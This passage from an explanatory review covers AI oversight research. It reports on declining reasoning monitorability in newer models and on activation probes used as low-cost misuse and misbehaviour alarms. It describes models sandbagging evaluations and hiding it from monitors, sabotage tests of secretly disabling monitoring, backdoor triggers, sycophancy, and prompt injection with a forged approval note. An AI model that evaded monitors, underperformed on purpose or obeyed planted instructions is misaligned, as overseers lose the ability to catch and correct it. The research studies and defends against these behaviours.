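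In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) argues that the breach cannot count as a failure of monitoring because nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning at the time. Henry, who develops activation probes, adds that neither report mentions anyone examining the research model's activations during or after the incident. Such evidence would not have depended on what the agents wrote.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

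OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with it, reports that the model's reasoning reveals substantially less than before. The comparison is mostly with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of the decline appeared when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. In tests by Guan and colleagues, a monitor that read only a model's reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. Astra tended to reason more briefly and sometimes wrote almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at length, but not in every test. For instance, a patient's own guess sometimes influenced Astra's diagnosis, while its reasoning gave what looked like independent medical grounds.

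Monitors that saw the whole record also generally did worse with Astra, while those that saw only actions and answers did better. Part of this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers acknowledged hints and patients' opinions more often. But in one sabotage exercise, Astra was easier to catch only because it concealed its actions less skillfully than Sol did.

OpenAI also tested how well the model could control its reasoning by giving it a problem and an arbitrary rule, such as to reason only in lowercase letters. A model that can follow such rules may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. The table shows these results and others from the system card, including two from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

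| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a rule about its reasoning (passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed a rule about its reasoning (UK institute's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor reading only the reasoning, when told to avoid detection | nearly 100% | under 11% |
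| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The figure in the first row was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, a slightly older model. The maths result may matter most in the long term, because it bears on whether a model needs to write down its reasoning at all. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate its score. The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

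The fourth row comes from a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. OpenAI told both models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. The monitor in the table was looking specifically for sandbagging. OpenAI also tried the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which sees the full record. That layer caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on these questions, even when the models hadn't been told to avoid detection. On coding tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging, and 2.1% when Astra was told to hide it.

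OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. This is a serious weakness, because developers use the evaluations a model might sandbag to decide which safeguards it needs. The weakness is partly an old one, since a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one, and a monitor therefore has little evidence except the reasoning. A monitor looking for sandbagging could detect it in Sol's reasoning, but often could not in Astra's.

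Sabotage was much easier to catch, because it requires actions. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out secret tasks such as disabling monitoring, a specialised monitor with the full record caught nearly all of the successful attempts. The monitoring system used in practice did less well at judging urgency, and sometimes gave a case too low a priority to page the security team.

In another exercise, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra about the monitor. It then caught a substantially smaller share, though nobody had asked Astra to hide. A monitor that read the full record still caught every attack.

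OpenAI also gave Astra secret maths problems that it could not solve without written reasoning, and a monitor with the full record detected this work every time. OpenAI infers that evasion may be a risk mainly for misconduct that takes little reasoning. The result is encouraging, but the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths, which is easier to recognise than a bad motive. Korbak and colleagues had already warned that even on hard tasks, the part of its reasoning that a model writes down may look harmless.

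### How worrying the decline is

OpenAI stresses in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its findings about evasion come largely from adversarial tests, in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. Such tests show what a model can do, but give little indication of how often it would evade detection unprompted. OpenAI adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

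The simulated coding tasks support this, since Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. A monitor produced those flags, so the drop could mean that Astra behaved better or that its misconduct was harder to see. Better behaviour is probably the main explanation, because the serious cases OpenAI describes involved visible actions, such as using a password without permission. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct.

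The caveat about adversarial tests does not apply to all the results. Astra's reasoning was also less informative on the ordinary tests, and in the planted-target exercise, merely mentioning the monitor reduced coverage. These results also make the March argument that a monitor would detect a model planning to evade it much weaker.

OpenAI does not yet know why Astra has greater control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and it does not think changes in the model's design explain the greater control. Astra's control increased as training went on, which had not happened with earlier models, and it rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning.

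Some critics doubt that greater ability fully explains the decline, which is steeper than the earlier trend would suggest. They point out that Astra makes some use of recurrent depth, a design that runs information through the same layers more than once. This weakens the argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text, although OpenAI believes the effect so far has been small. OpenAI could reverse a design choice or a training mistake, but if the decline comes from greater ability, other companies' models should show it too.

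Developers may be able to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October 2026, reports that such training worked in a range of settings, both for models whose reasoning had become less informative and for models whose reasoning had not. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or a model that actively tried to evade monitoring.

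OpenAI says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are safe, but the system card does not give the limit. If later models continue the trend, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misconduct, so it is also investigating monitors that read a model's activations.

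## Activation probes as low-cost alarms

By the end of October 2026, OpenAI was routinely using activation probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of its internal monitoring, ahead of a language model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates it, and the staff who respond. Probes suit the first layer because they need very little compute. A text monitor has to run the whole transcript through a second language model, while a probe does a small calculation on numbers the monitored model has already computed. But the best text monitors are often more accurate, so developers tend to run a probe on everything and a slower monitor on a small part of it.

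### How to build a probe

The developer starts by collecting texts and labelling each one as bad or harmless. Bad examples are often scarce. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested probes on spam and honesty tasks. They found that when only a few bad examples were available, combining them with many harmless ones worked better, on average, than using equal numbers of each.

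Next, the developer runs every text through the model that the probe will monitor and records the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and produces 8,192 activations per token at each layer, so a 100-token message yields 819,200 numbers from a single layer. To get one score for the message, the developer combines the activations across tokens, which is called pooling. The simplest way is to average them.

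The developer then fits a logistic regression, which turns the pooled activations into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

Here a is the list of pooled activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w·a is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a total penalty, which adds up −log(score) for each bad text and −log(1 − score) for each harmless one. A harmless text with a score of 0.6 adds 0.9 to the penalty, and one with a score of 0.99 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes count for much more. The language model does not change. The developer then runs the probe on texts it was not trained on and chooses a threshold.

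As an invented example, suppose a model has only two activations per token and reads the messages "Brakes failed yesterday" and "Brakes failed in-game", with each word as one token. The activations are (3, 0) for "brakes", (2, 0) for "failed", (0, 1) for "yesterday" and (0, 4) for "in-game". The first two words have the same activations in both messages because the model computes them before it reaches the third word. With weights of (2, −1), the weighted sums for the four words are 6, 4, −1 and −4, so the first message averages 3 and the second averages 2. With b at −2.5, their scores are 0.62 and 0.38, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the real brake failure.

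Other kinds of pooling give some tokens more influence than others. Softmax pooling weights each token by exp(v/T), where v is the token's value, as calculated above, and T is a setting called the temperature. Tokens that look bad therefore count for more. Attention pooling weights each token by exp(q·a), where q is a second list of weights that the probe learns, so it can learn how much weight to give a token separately from what the token implies. The table uses T = 1 and q = (0, 1), and gives the pooled values before adding b.

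| Pooling | "Brakes failed yesterday" | "Brakes failed in-game" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Softmax | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| Attention | 1.54 | −3.68 |

With the maximum or this softmax, the alarming words outweigh the word that makes the second message harmless. Attention pooling gives "in-game" 96% of the weight, so the two messages' scores end up far apart. Real activations don't have such clear meanings, and a developer would fit new weights for each kind of pooling.

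### Spotting high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe to detect conversations in which a model's answer or action could lead to serious harm. A sincere request for medical advice can qualify, so the probe finds conversations worth watching rather than misconduct.

All the training texts were synthetic. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations that involved similar people but different stakes. In one pair, a teacher and her students either discovered that a chemical plant was dumping waste in the sea or noticed that their class was losing interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send. The researchers removed ambiguous messages and many that contained giveaway words such as "minor", which left about 8,000 messages in four languages.

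They trained the probe on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on six varied datasets, most of them real. These included medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, posts about mental health, and attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. The probe with attention pooling had an average AUROC of 0.916. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to monitor the text, scored 0.929, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.877. Mean and softmax pooling did nearly as well as attention pooling, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on most of its words.

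These figures overstate how well every monitor in the comparison performs, because GPT-4o labelled the test sets and the researchers dropped the cases it found ambiguous. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe still caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best text monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could safely trigger action against users by itself. They suggest running the probe at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more, and passing the cases it flags to a more careful check.

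The probe did worse than almost all the text monitors on the mental health posts, and the researchers do not know why. Labelled examples from the setting where the probe will be used can help a great deal. On the datasets where the researchers tried this, 32 examples clearly improved the probe, and with more it overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. They did not give the text monitors the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probe. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that some probes on GPT-4o beat prompting without these extra examples. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to training data that was closer to the test data, and to the work McKenzie's team had put into improving its own prompts.

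A text monitor based on Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 billion operations per token. By the researchers' formula, the attention probe needs 16,384, or two for each activation. The 8-billion-parameter monitor therefore needs about 980,000 times as many operations as the probe, and the 70-billion-parameter monitor needs more than eight million times as many.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe scores every case and a text monitor scores only some of them. They sent the text monitor the cases where the probe seemed least certain, meaning those closest to its median score, and averaged the two scores. When the text monitor was a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the task, the cascade matched that monitor's AUROC while running it on only 40% of cases. Several cascades outperformed both their probe and their text monitor, which suggests that the two make different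 mistakes. The cascade with the prompted 70-billion-parameter model used less compute than that model alone but did not outperform it.

Forwarding the conversations with middle scores makes sense in a test where half the conversations are high-stakes, because the median falls near the boundary. In a service where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the median conversation is harmless, and the researchers say they would not recommend this rule for real use. An operator would more likely forward the conversations with the highest scores. In the service described earlier, 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and the text monitor has 90% coverage and a 1% false-positive rate. If a probe first forwards 5% of the harmless conversations and 90% of the harmful ones, the text monitor processes about 50,000 conversations instead of a million. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the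 text monitor catches 81 harmful conversations instead of 90, and false alerts fall from 9,999 to about 500. The real drop in false alerts would be smaller, because some harmless conversations would trigger both monitors.

### When the activations are not free

These savings depend on the monitored model already answering the user, so that its activations exist anyway. To probe a transcript stored as text, the operator would have to run Llama-3.3-70B over it again, using about 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as Llama-3.1-8B would need to read it. A company that rents a model from another usually cannot get its activations.

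Even the company that runs a model may not have easy access to the model's activations. Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that researchers built most tools for reading activations for offline study, so the tools do not run inside the software that serves models to the public. Khatri's own open-source tool offers two ways to run a probe there. The model can wait for the probe's score before it produces another token, which lets the probe stop a response partway through. Or the probe can run in the background, which adds no delay but may raise the alarm after the user has read the answer. An operator who makes the model wait must also decide whether to block a request or let it through unchecked when the probe fails to respond in time.

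Alfano and colleagues measured the delay caused by their cyber-misuse probe on Beam, Reflection AI's language model, which they ran on four processors for 64 simultaneous users. Users received each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware. The probe still takes little compute, though far more than a millionth of what a text monitor uses.

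### Very long prompts in Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main difficulty was long prompts, because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens and an attacker can put a short harmful request before, after or between entire code repositories.

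Mean pooling fails badly on such a prompt. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 8 each and the other 899,900 score −2. The average is −1.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but it gives harmless text many more chances to set off the alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of causing a false alarm. The researchers' results show both problems.

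| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Probe chosen by the researchers | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

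The chosen probe calculates an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. A short harmful request can fill a whole run, whereas one odd token in harmless code is less likely to push the average over the threshold. The researchers trained this probe only on short prompts. An ordinary attention probe could also handle long prompts if trained on them, but that training was 22 times as expensive.

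Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by weighting each kind of error. Flagging an ordinary harmless prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack, which counted two and a half times as much as flagging a harmless security question that resembled an attack. On a weighted error rate of this kind, the chosen probe scored 2.64% and Flash scored 2.04%, but Flash costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. The weights suit a public service in which attacks are rare, but they make the two monitors look more alike than they are. The probe missed about twice as many attacks that another model had rewritten as stories as Flash did, and 26% of attacks that built up over several messages, compared with Flash's 14%.

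The researchers' cascade used the probe's classification when the score was below a low threshold or above a high one, and sent the prompts in between to Flash. Sending about 8% of the prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

Google has since used these findings to deploy misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic combines linear probes with text classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

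### Watching agents at work

An agent's session can contain hours of legitimate work and a few harmful commands, so an alarm is more useful if it goes off at those commands. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million separately labelled passages. The probe also keeps a running memory of the session, so each token's score can reflect what came before. When they trained similar probes with a single label for each session, those probes were slightly better at recognising sessions that contained harm but much worse at finding the harmful passages.

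The probe caught 20 percentage points more of the harmful passages than Kimi K3, a text monitor. But when one alarm anywhere in a harmful session is enough, the probe caught 94.1% of sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe also wrongly flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. Its clear advantage is in finding where the harm is while the agent is still working.

Text monitors raised fewer false alarms on ordinary work. Across 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, the probe flagged 0.56% (about 18 sessions) and the text monitor Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% (one session). The comparison is inexact because the text monitors read whole sessions and their thresholds were chosen separately. Still, for a company with a million sessions a day, the difference would be more than 5,000 interrupted sessions daily. Text monitors were also better at separating isolated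 harmful requests from harmless security questions when few false alarms were acceptable.

The probe owes part of its success to the language model that labelled its training data. That model, itself a text monitor, often made several calls per passage, while Kimi K3 had to give its verdict in a single call. As Alfano and colleagues point out, the probe can outperform a text monitor limited to one call without being better than the one that labelled its data. A developer can run the slower monitor once, to train the probe, and then use the probe to approximate its judgments on every token with little compute.

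Other companies have built similar alarms. Alex Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI described a probe in November 2026. According to Alfano and colleagues' comparison of designs, it uses a small neural network and a form of attention pooling, and was trained on labels for whole turns of a conversation. Goodfire has described cyber-misuse monitors for Kimi K3 but has not openly released the software that connects them to the model. Its researchers have also worked on detecting reward hacking, in which a model games its tests instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such monitors work. Reflection AI was also testing a probe for its own model.

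A reliable probe for deception would be even more valuable, but it is harder to test. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that linear probes could detect strategic deception, and McKenzie and colleagues describe the detection as reliable across diverse datasets. In earlier work, Anthropic used models it had trained to behave well until a hidden trigger appeared. Its researchers built a probe from the difference between a model's activations after the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe predicted when the model would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, though the researchers had built it without using any information about the trigger or the misbehaviour. They could check the probe only because they had built in the trigger themselves, and they left open whether the method would work on a model that had become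 deceptive without anyone intending it.

### Turning a score into an alarm

A probe with an excellent AUROC may still be useless as an alarm. Gao's probe, for example, caught none of 38 bad cases. Gao's audit of four tasks identifies several reasons for this, which require different remedies.

One is a shortage of harmless examples. Suppose that an operator wants to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. The most cautious usable threshold is the highest score among the harmless examples. If the true false-positive rate at some score is 5%, the chance that all m independent harmless examples fall below it is 0.95^m. The operator needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so

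m ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) ≈ 58.4.

That requires at least 59 harmless examples. A limit of 1% would require 299, and a limit of 0.01%, which would make alerts manageable in a service with very little misuse, would require almost 30,000. Ten passages from the same task do not count as ten examples, because they are not independent. For one task, in which an agent used customer-management software, Gao had 23 harmless examples, too few to set any threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and its false-positive rate of zero could be mistaken for a perfect result.

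With slightly more examples, an operator can set a threshold but may have to set it very high. Gao had 69 harmless examples for the task of finding high-stakes messages, which McKenzie and colleagues also studied. The probe's AUROC was 0.945. At the threshold meant to allow up to 5% false alarms, it caught 50% of the high-stakes messages and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. More harmless examples might have justified a lower threshold, but they would not help where harmless and harmful scores overlap. Gao found that overlap was the main problem at the 5% threshold when a probe had to predict whether a model would refuse a request.

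A threshold can also stop working when the tasks change. Gao set one to keep a probe's false alarm rate at or below 10% for an agent that used office tools, but the rate was 18.7% on new tasks. An average can also hide a high rate on one kind of task. In the same test, a monitor that used only the visible record wrongly flagged 2.7% of cases overall at its stricter setting, but all of those false alarms came from tasks in the chat program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

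Choosing the probe with the best AUROC can make the alarm worse. Gao retrained the refusal probe for the part of the ranking where few false alarms occur. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data, and the same approach made the probe much worse at the 5% setting.

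### What a reviewer can learn from a score

A probe score of 0.97 seldom means a 97% chance that something is wrong. Suppose a developer trained a probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and 97% of the texts with this score in such a mix are harmful. The odds of harm are then about 32 to 1. In a service where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 309, or a 0.3% chance. Many probes' scores are inaccurate as probabilities even on a balanced mix. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes' scores were generally lower than the true share of high-stakes cases, by an amount that varied between datasets. A reviewer can learn more from the record of earlier alerts, for example that 12 of the last 400 with similar scores were real.

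The score also doesn't show what kind of harm the probe detected, who was responsible, or whether the probe reacted to the meaning of the text or to a single word. McKenzie and colleagues wrote messages to find out what misled their probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Phrases that sounded ethical, such as "responsible money laundering", could make it miss a harmful message. A reviewer could test a real alert in the same way, by deleting a suspicious word and scoring the message again. This would show which words affected the score, but the reviewer would still have to judge whether they should have.

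A probe that scores every token shows a reviewer where to start reading. In one of Alfano and colleagues' sessions, a user presented a request as routine work on a billing system that was going out of service. The probe raised no alarm at the first step, an inventory, but it raised one when the user asked the agent to overwrite a database with random data so that nobody could recover it. It raised another when the agent began to comply. Kimi K3 flagged neither passage. The probe's output didn't explain the problem, but a reviewer who read the highlighted command would quickly see what it would destroy. The reviewer would still need to check the company's records to find out whether the user had permission to destroy it.

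Across 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe's first alert fell within the first harmful passage in 56% of cases, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alert. A reviewer who read only from the first alert onwards would therefore miss the beginning of the harm in more than a quarter of the sessions. The researchers also read passages in harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but the labelling model had marked as harmless, and many seemed harmful. They could check this because people could read the evidence in the text.

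## Whether activations reveal more than the transcript

The harm that Reflection AI's probe flagged was often visible in the text. Activations encode the words a model is processing, so probes in general may succeed only by detecting words that reveal the behaviour. A text monitor could read those words directly, and reviewers could check its alerts more easily.

### Probes that pick up on words

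Gao puts the doubt in mathematical form. Let O be all the text a model has processed, A its activations, and Y whether it misbehaves. The model's weights are fixed, so A = f(O) for some fixed function f. Any rule that uses the activations, h(A), is therefore also a rule about the text, h(f(O)). In the notation of information theory,

I(Y; A | O) = 0,

which means that someone who already has the text can learn nothing more about Y from the activations.

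This is true of an ideal monitor with unlimited data and computing power. Similarly, a chess position determines the best move, but players still learn from a computer's analysis. Activations can help a real monitor because the model has already processed the text in ways the monitor would struggle to reproduce. The equation also assumes that the monitor has everything the model read and every transcript comes from the same model.

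Some probes seem to respond mainly to vocabulary. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words cut the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. That is far worse than guessing, so the remaining words pushed the probes toward wrong answers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a milder case. Its probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keywords, but much of the advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

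Other probes capture more than vocabulary. The probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) predicted which capabilities a request called for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got every label right for 60% of requests, compared with 36% to 39% for three trained text classifiers. But those classifiers relied on word counts, short phrases or a general-purpose numerical summary of the text. A capable language model that read the requests might have closed much of the gap.

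### Controls for added information

A fair test needs a text-only baseline with equal training. In the high-stakes experiments described earlier, the probe outperformed a large text monitor only after receiving labelled examples that the text monitor did not get. Gao came closer to an equal comparison by training monitors on features of the text, on activations, and on both. The table shows how much each caught at a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms.

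| What the monitor had to predict | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is high-stakes | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 2 of 38 | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 |

The largest gain from adding activations was 26 points, on high-stakes messages, although AUROC rose only from 0.940 with text alone to 0.957 with text and activations. This gain is also the least informative, because the text-only monitor for those messages used only features of the wording. For refusals, the text-only monitor also had forecasts from a language model much larger than the one it was monitoring, and activations still helped.

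Researchers should also remove telltale text, such as an instruction to misbehave, before they compare monitors. Hiding it only from the text monitor gives the probe an unfair advantage. Even hiding it from both may not be enough, because the activations for the model's answer can still contain information carried forward from the instruction.

In another control, the researchers run the same conversation through the model again under slightly different conditions and train a second monitor on the new activations. If this monitor predicts the original behaviour as well as the first, the first did not depend on anything specific to the original run.

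The bad and harmless examples should also come from the same model. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that worked from numerical summaries of text. It caught 89% of cases when the examples came from a mixture of models, but 2% when the honest and dishonest texts came from the same one, because it had learned to identify which model wrote the text. Formatting can also mislead probes. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes that seemed to detect whether a model recognised it was being tested responded overwhelmingly to the standard layout of test questions.

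### Replaying the same conversation

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) used the altered run as its main control. The first task concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The model was given an anecdote from an online forum and had to judge whether the author was in the wrong, answering only "A" or "B" with no written reasoning. The prompt also contained a hint, such as the user's opinion that the author was in the wrong. The researchers kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer, then checked how it answered without the hint. The monitor had to predict, without seeing this second answer, whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

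The model's final answer agrees with the hint in every case, so the monitor has to use other evidence to work out whether the model would have given the same answer without it. If an anecdote's narrator stole from a friend, for example, the model would probably condemn the theft with or without a hint, but a hint could change its judgment of a petty quarrel over a board game.

The second task involved prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material an agent reads. An agent had to accept or reject a proposed code change. The file it fetched included a note claiming that a human had already approved the change and telling the agent to accept it. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. The researchers tested four models on the first task but only two on the second, because the larger models either accepted nearly every change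 or rejected nearly every one.

Their monitor was more flexible than an ordinary probe on a single layer. It was a small set of extra weights switched on inside the model after the conversation ended. The model then used the stored results of its earlier computation to answer a question such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" To test whether such a monitor could use information absent from the text, the researchers added a fixed random pattern to the activations in some runs and subtracted it in others. The monitor learned to distinguish the two kinds of run.

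They then trained separate monitors on the original run and on three altered ones. One replayed the conversation word for word after a message explaining that it was a replay. Another put the same words in a single user message. The last used a paraphrase of the anecdote. Each monitor predicted what the model had done in the original run. The table gives the average AUROC over five rounds of training on the sycophancy task.

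| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replayed word for word | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words, reformatted | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Logit margin, no training | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Model asked directly, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

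The logit margin is a simple calculation from the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers:

margin = log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer).

If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45, the margin is −0.2. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is −4.6. A margin near zero means the model was almost undecided, so the hint could easily have tipped it. The margin alone scored 0.92 to 0.96, and a developer should use a more complicated activation monitor only if it beats the margin. The margin is a less dependable baseline on other tasks. When Qwen3-14B reviewed code, the margin scored only 0.56, compared with 0.94 for the monitor trained on the original run. With Gemma-4-12B, the margin scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance.

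The original run's largest advantage over the strongest altered run was only 0.014, for Qwen3-32B on the sycophancy task. One reason is that a replay puts the same words through the same weights. The model again computes how blameworthy the author seems and how close the decision is, so the replay gives a monitor nearly as much information. There was also little room for improvement, because the best altered run for Qwen3-32B already scored about 0.96. A gain of 0.014 removes about a third of the remaining shortfall. The original run had the highest average of the four runs in all six combinations of model and task, though for Gemma-4-12B on the sycophancy task its lead over the two word-for-word versions could be due to chance.

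Activations from the original run helped most in cases where paraphrasing the anecdote changed the model's answer without the hint. These made up about 17% of the test cases for Qwen3-14B. Every method did worse on them, and the logit margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The monitor trained on the original run did best on these cases for all four models, often by a wider margin than usual. One would expect this, because when changing a few words can reverse a decision, activations from a slightly different run may reflect a different decision. This mismatch probably also explains part of the paraphrase monitor's poor overall score.

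Access to the original run also helped when the monitor saw only a conversation without a hint and had to predict whether adding one would change the answer. So the monitor was not just detecting traces of a model giving in. But in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three methods of describing activations failed to turn information about a hint into usable text, even though a probe detected that information in the activations.

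Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. Overall, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Both models were right or both were wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so signs of difficulty in one model were useful for predicting difficulty in the other. On questions where the two models differed, a model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions but no better for mathematics. Whether a model remembers a fact depends on that model, whereas any capable reader may be able to tell that a maths problem is difficult.

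Every trained monitor in the table reads the activations of the model it monitors, so none of the altered runs that Oldfield and colleagues used is a text-only baseline. Their results show that a replay can mostly replace the original run, but not whether a separate text monitor could do as well. In practice, a company that kept only its transcripts could replay them later and lose little accuracy, as long as it still had the model and could afford the computing.

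### Removing the telltale text

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (Boxo et al., 2026) tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias before and after removing text that gave the behaviour away, including system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and reasoning that discussed the behaviour. Removing this text cut the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers routinely remove such text when they test monitors that read a model's output, so comparisons that left it in for probes have probably favoured the probes.

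The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probe's AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 when it could use the telltale text. For sandbagging it was 0.51, little better than chance, compared with 0.89.

The probe's failure in the sandbagging test has two possible explanations. The probe may have missed a deception that the activations contained, or the model may have learned to produce wrong answers without anything in its activations that amounted to hiding the right ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows that models trained to lie for such tests often don't hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about. When a model lacks the belief, a probe may fail because there is no lie to detect, or succeed by detecting something other than lying.

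In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) compared a monitor that received a deception probe's score for each token with one that did not. They describe the gains from existing probes as "weak but encouraging". This comparison is close to the decision developers face, because they can add a probe and keep the text monitor.

Newer probes have done better against text monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 examples and tested them on agents that secretly pursued a second task. In one set of tests, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The gap was much wider at a 1% false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen model they tested, a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began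 than the text monitor Kimi K3 did. But the text monitors were given only instructions and no training examples. They also could not see the agent's reasoning or system prompt, traces of which may have remained in the activations.

### The UK institute's sandbagging tests

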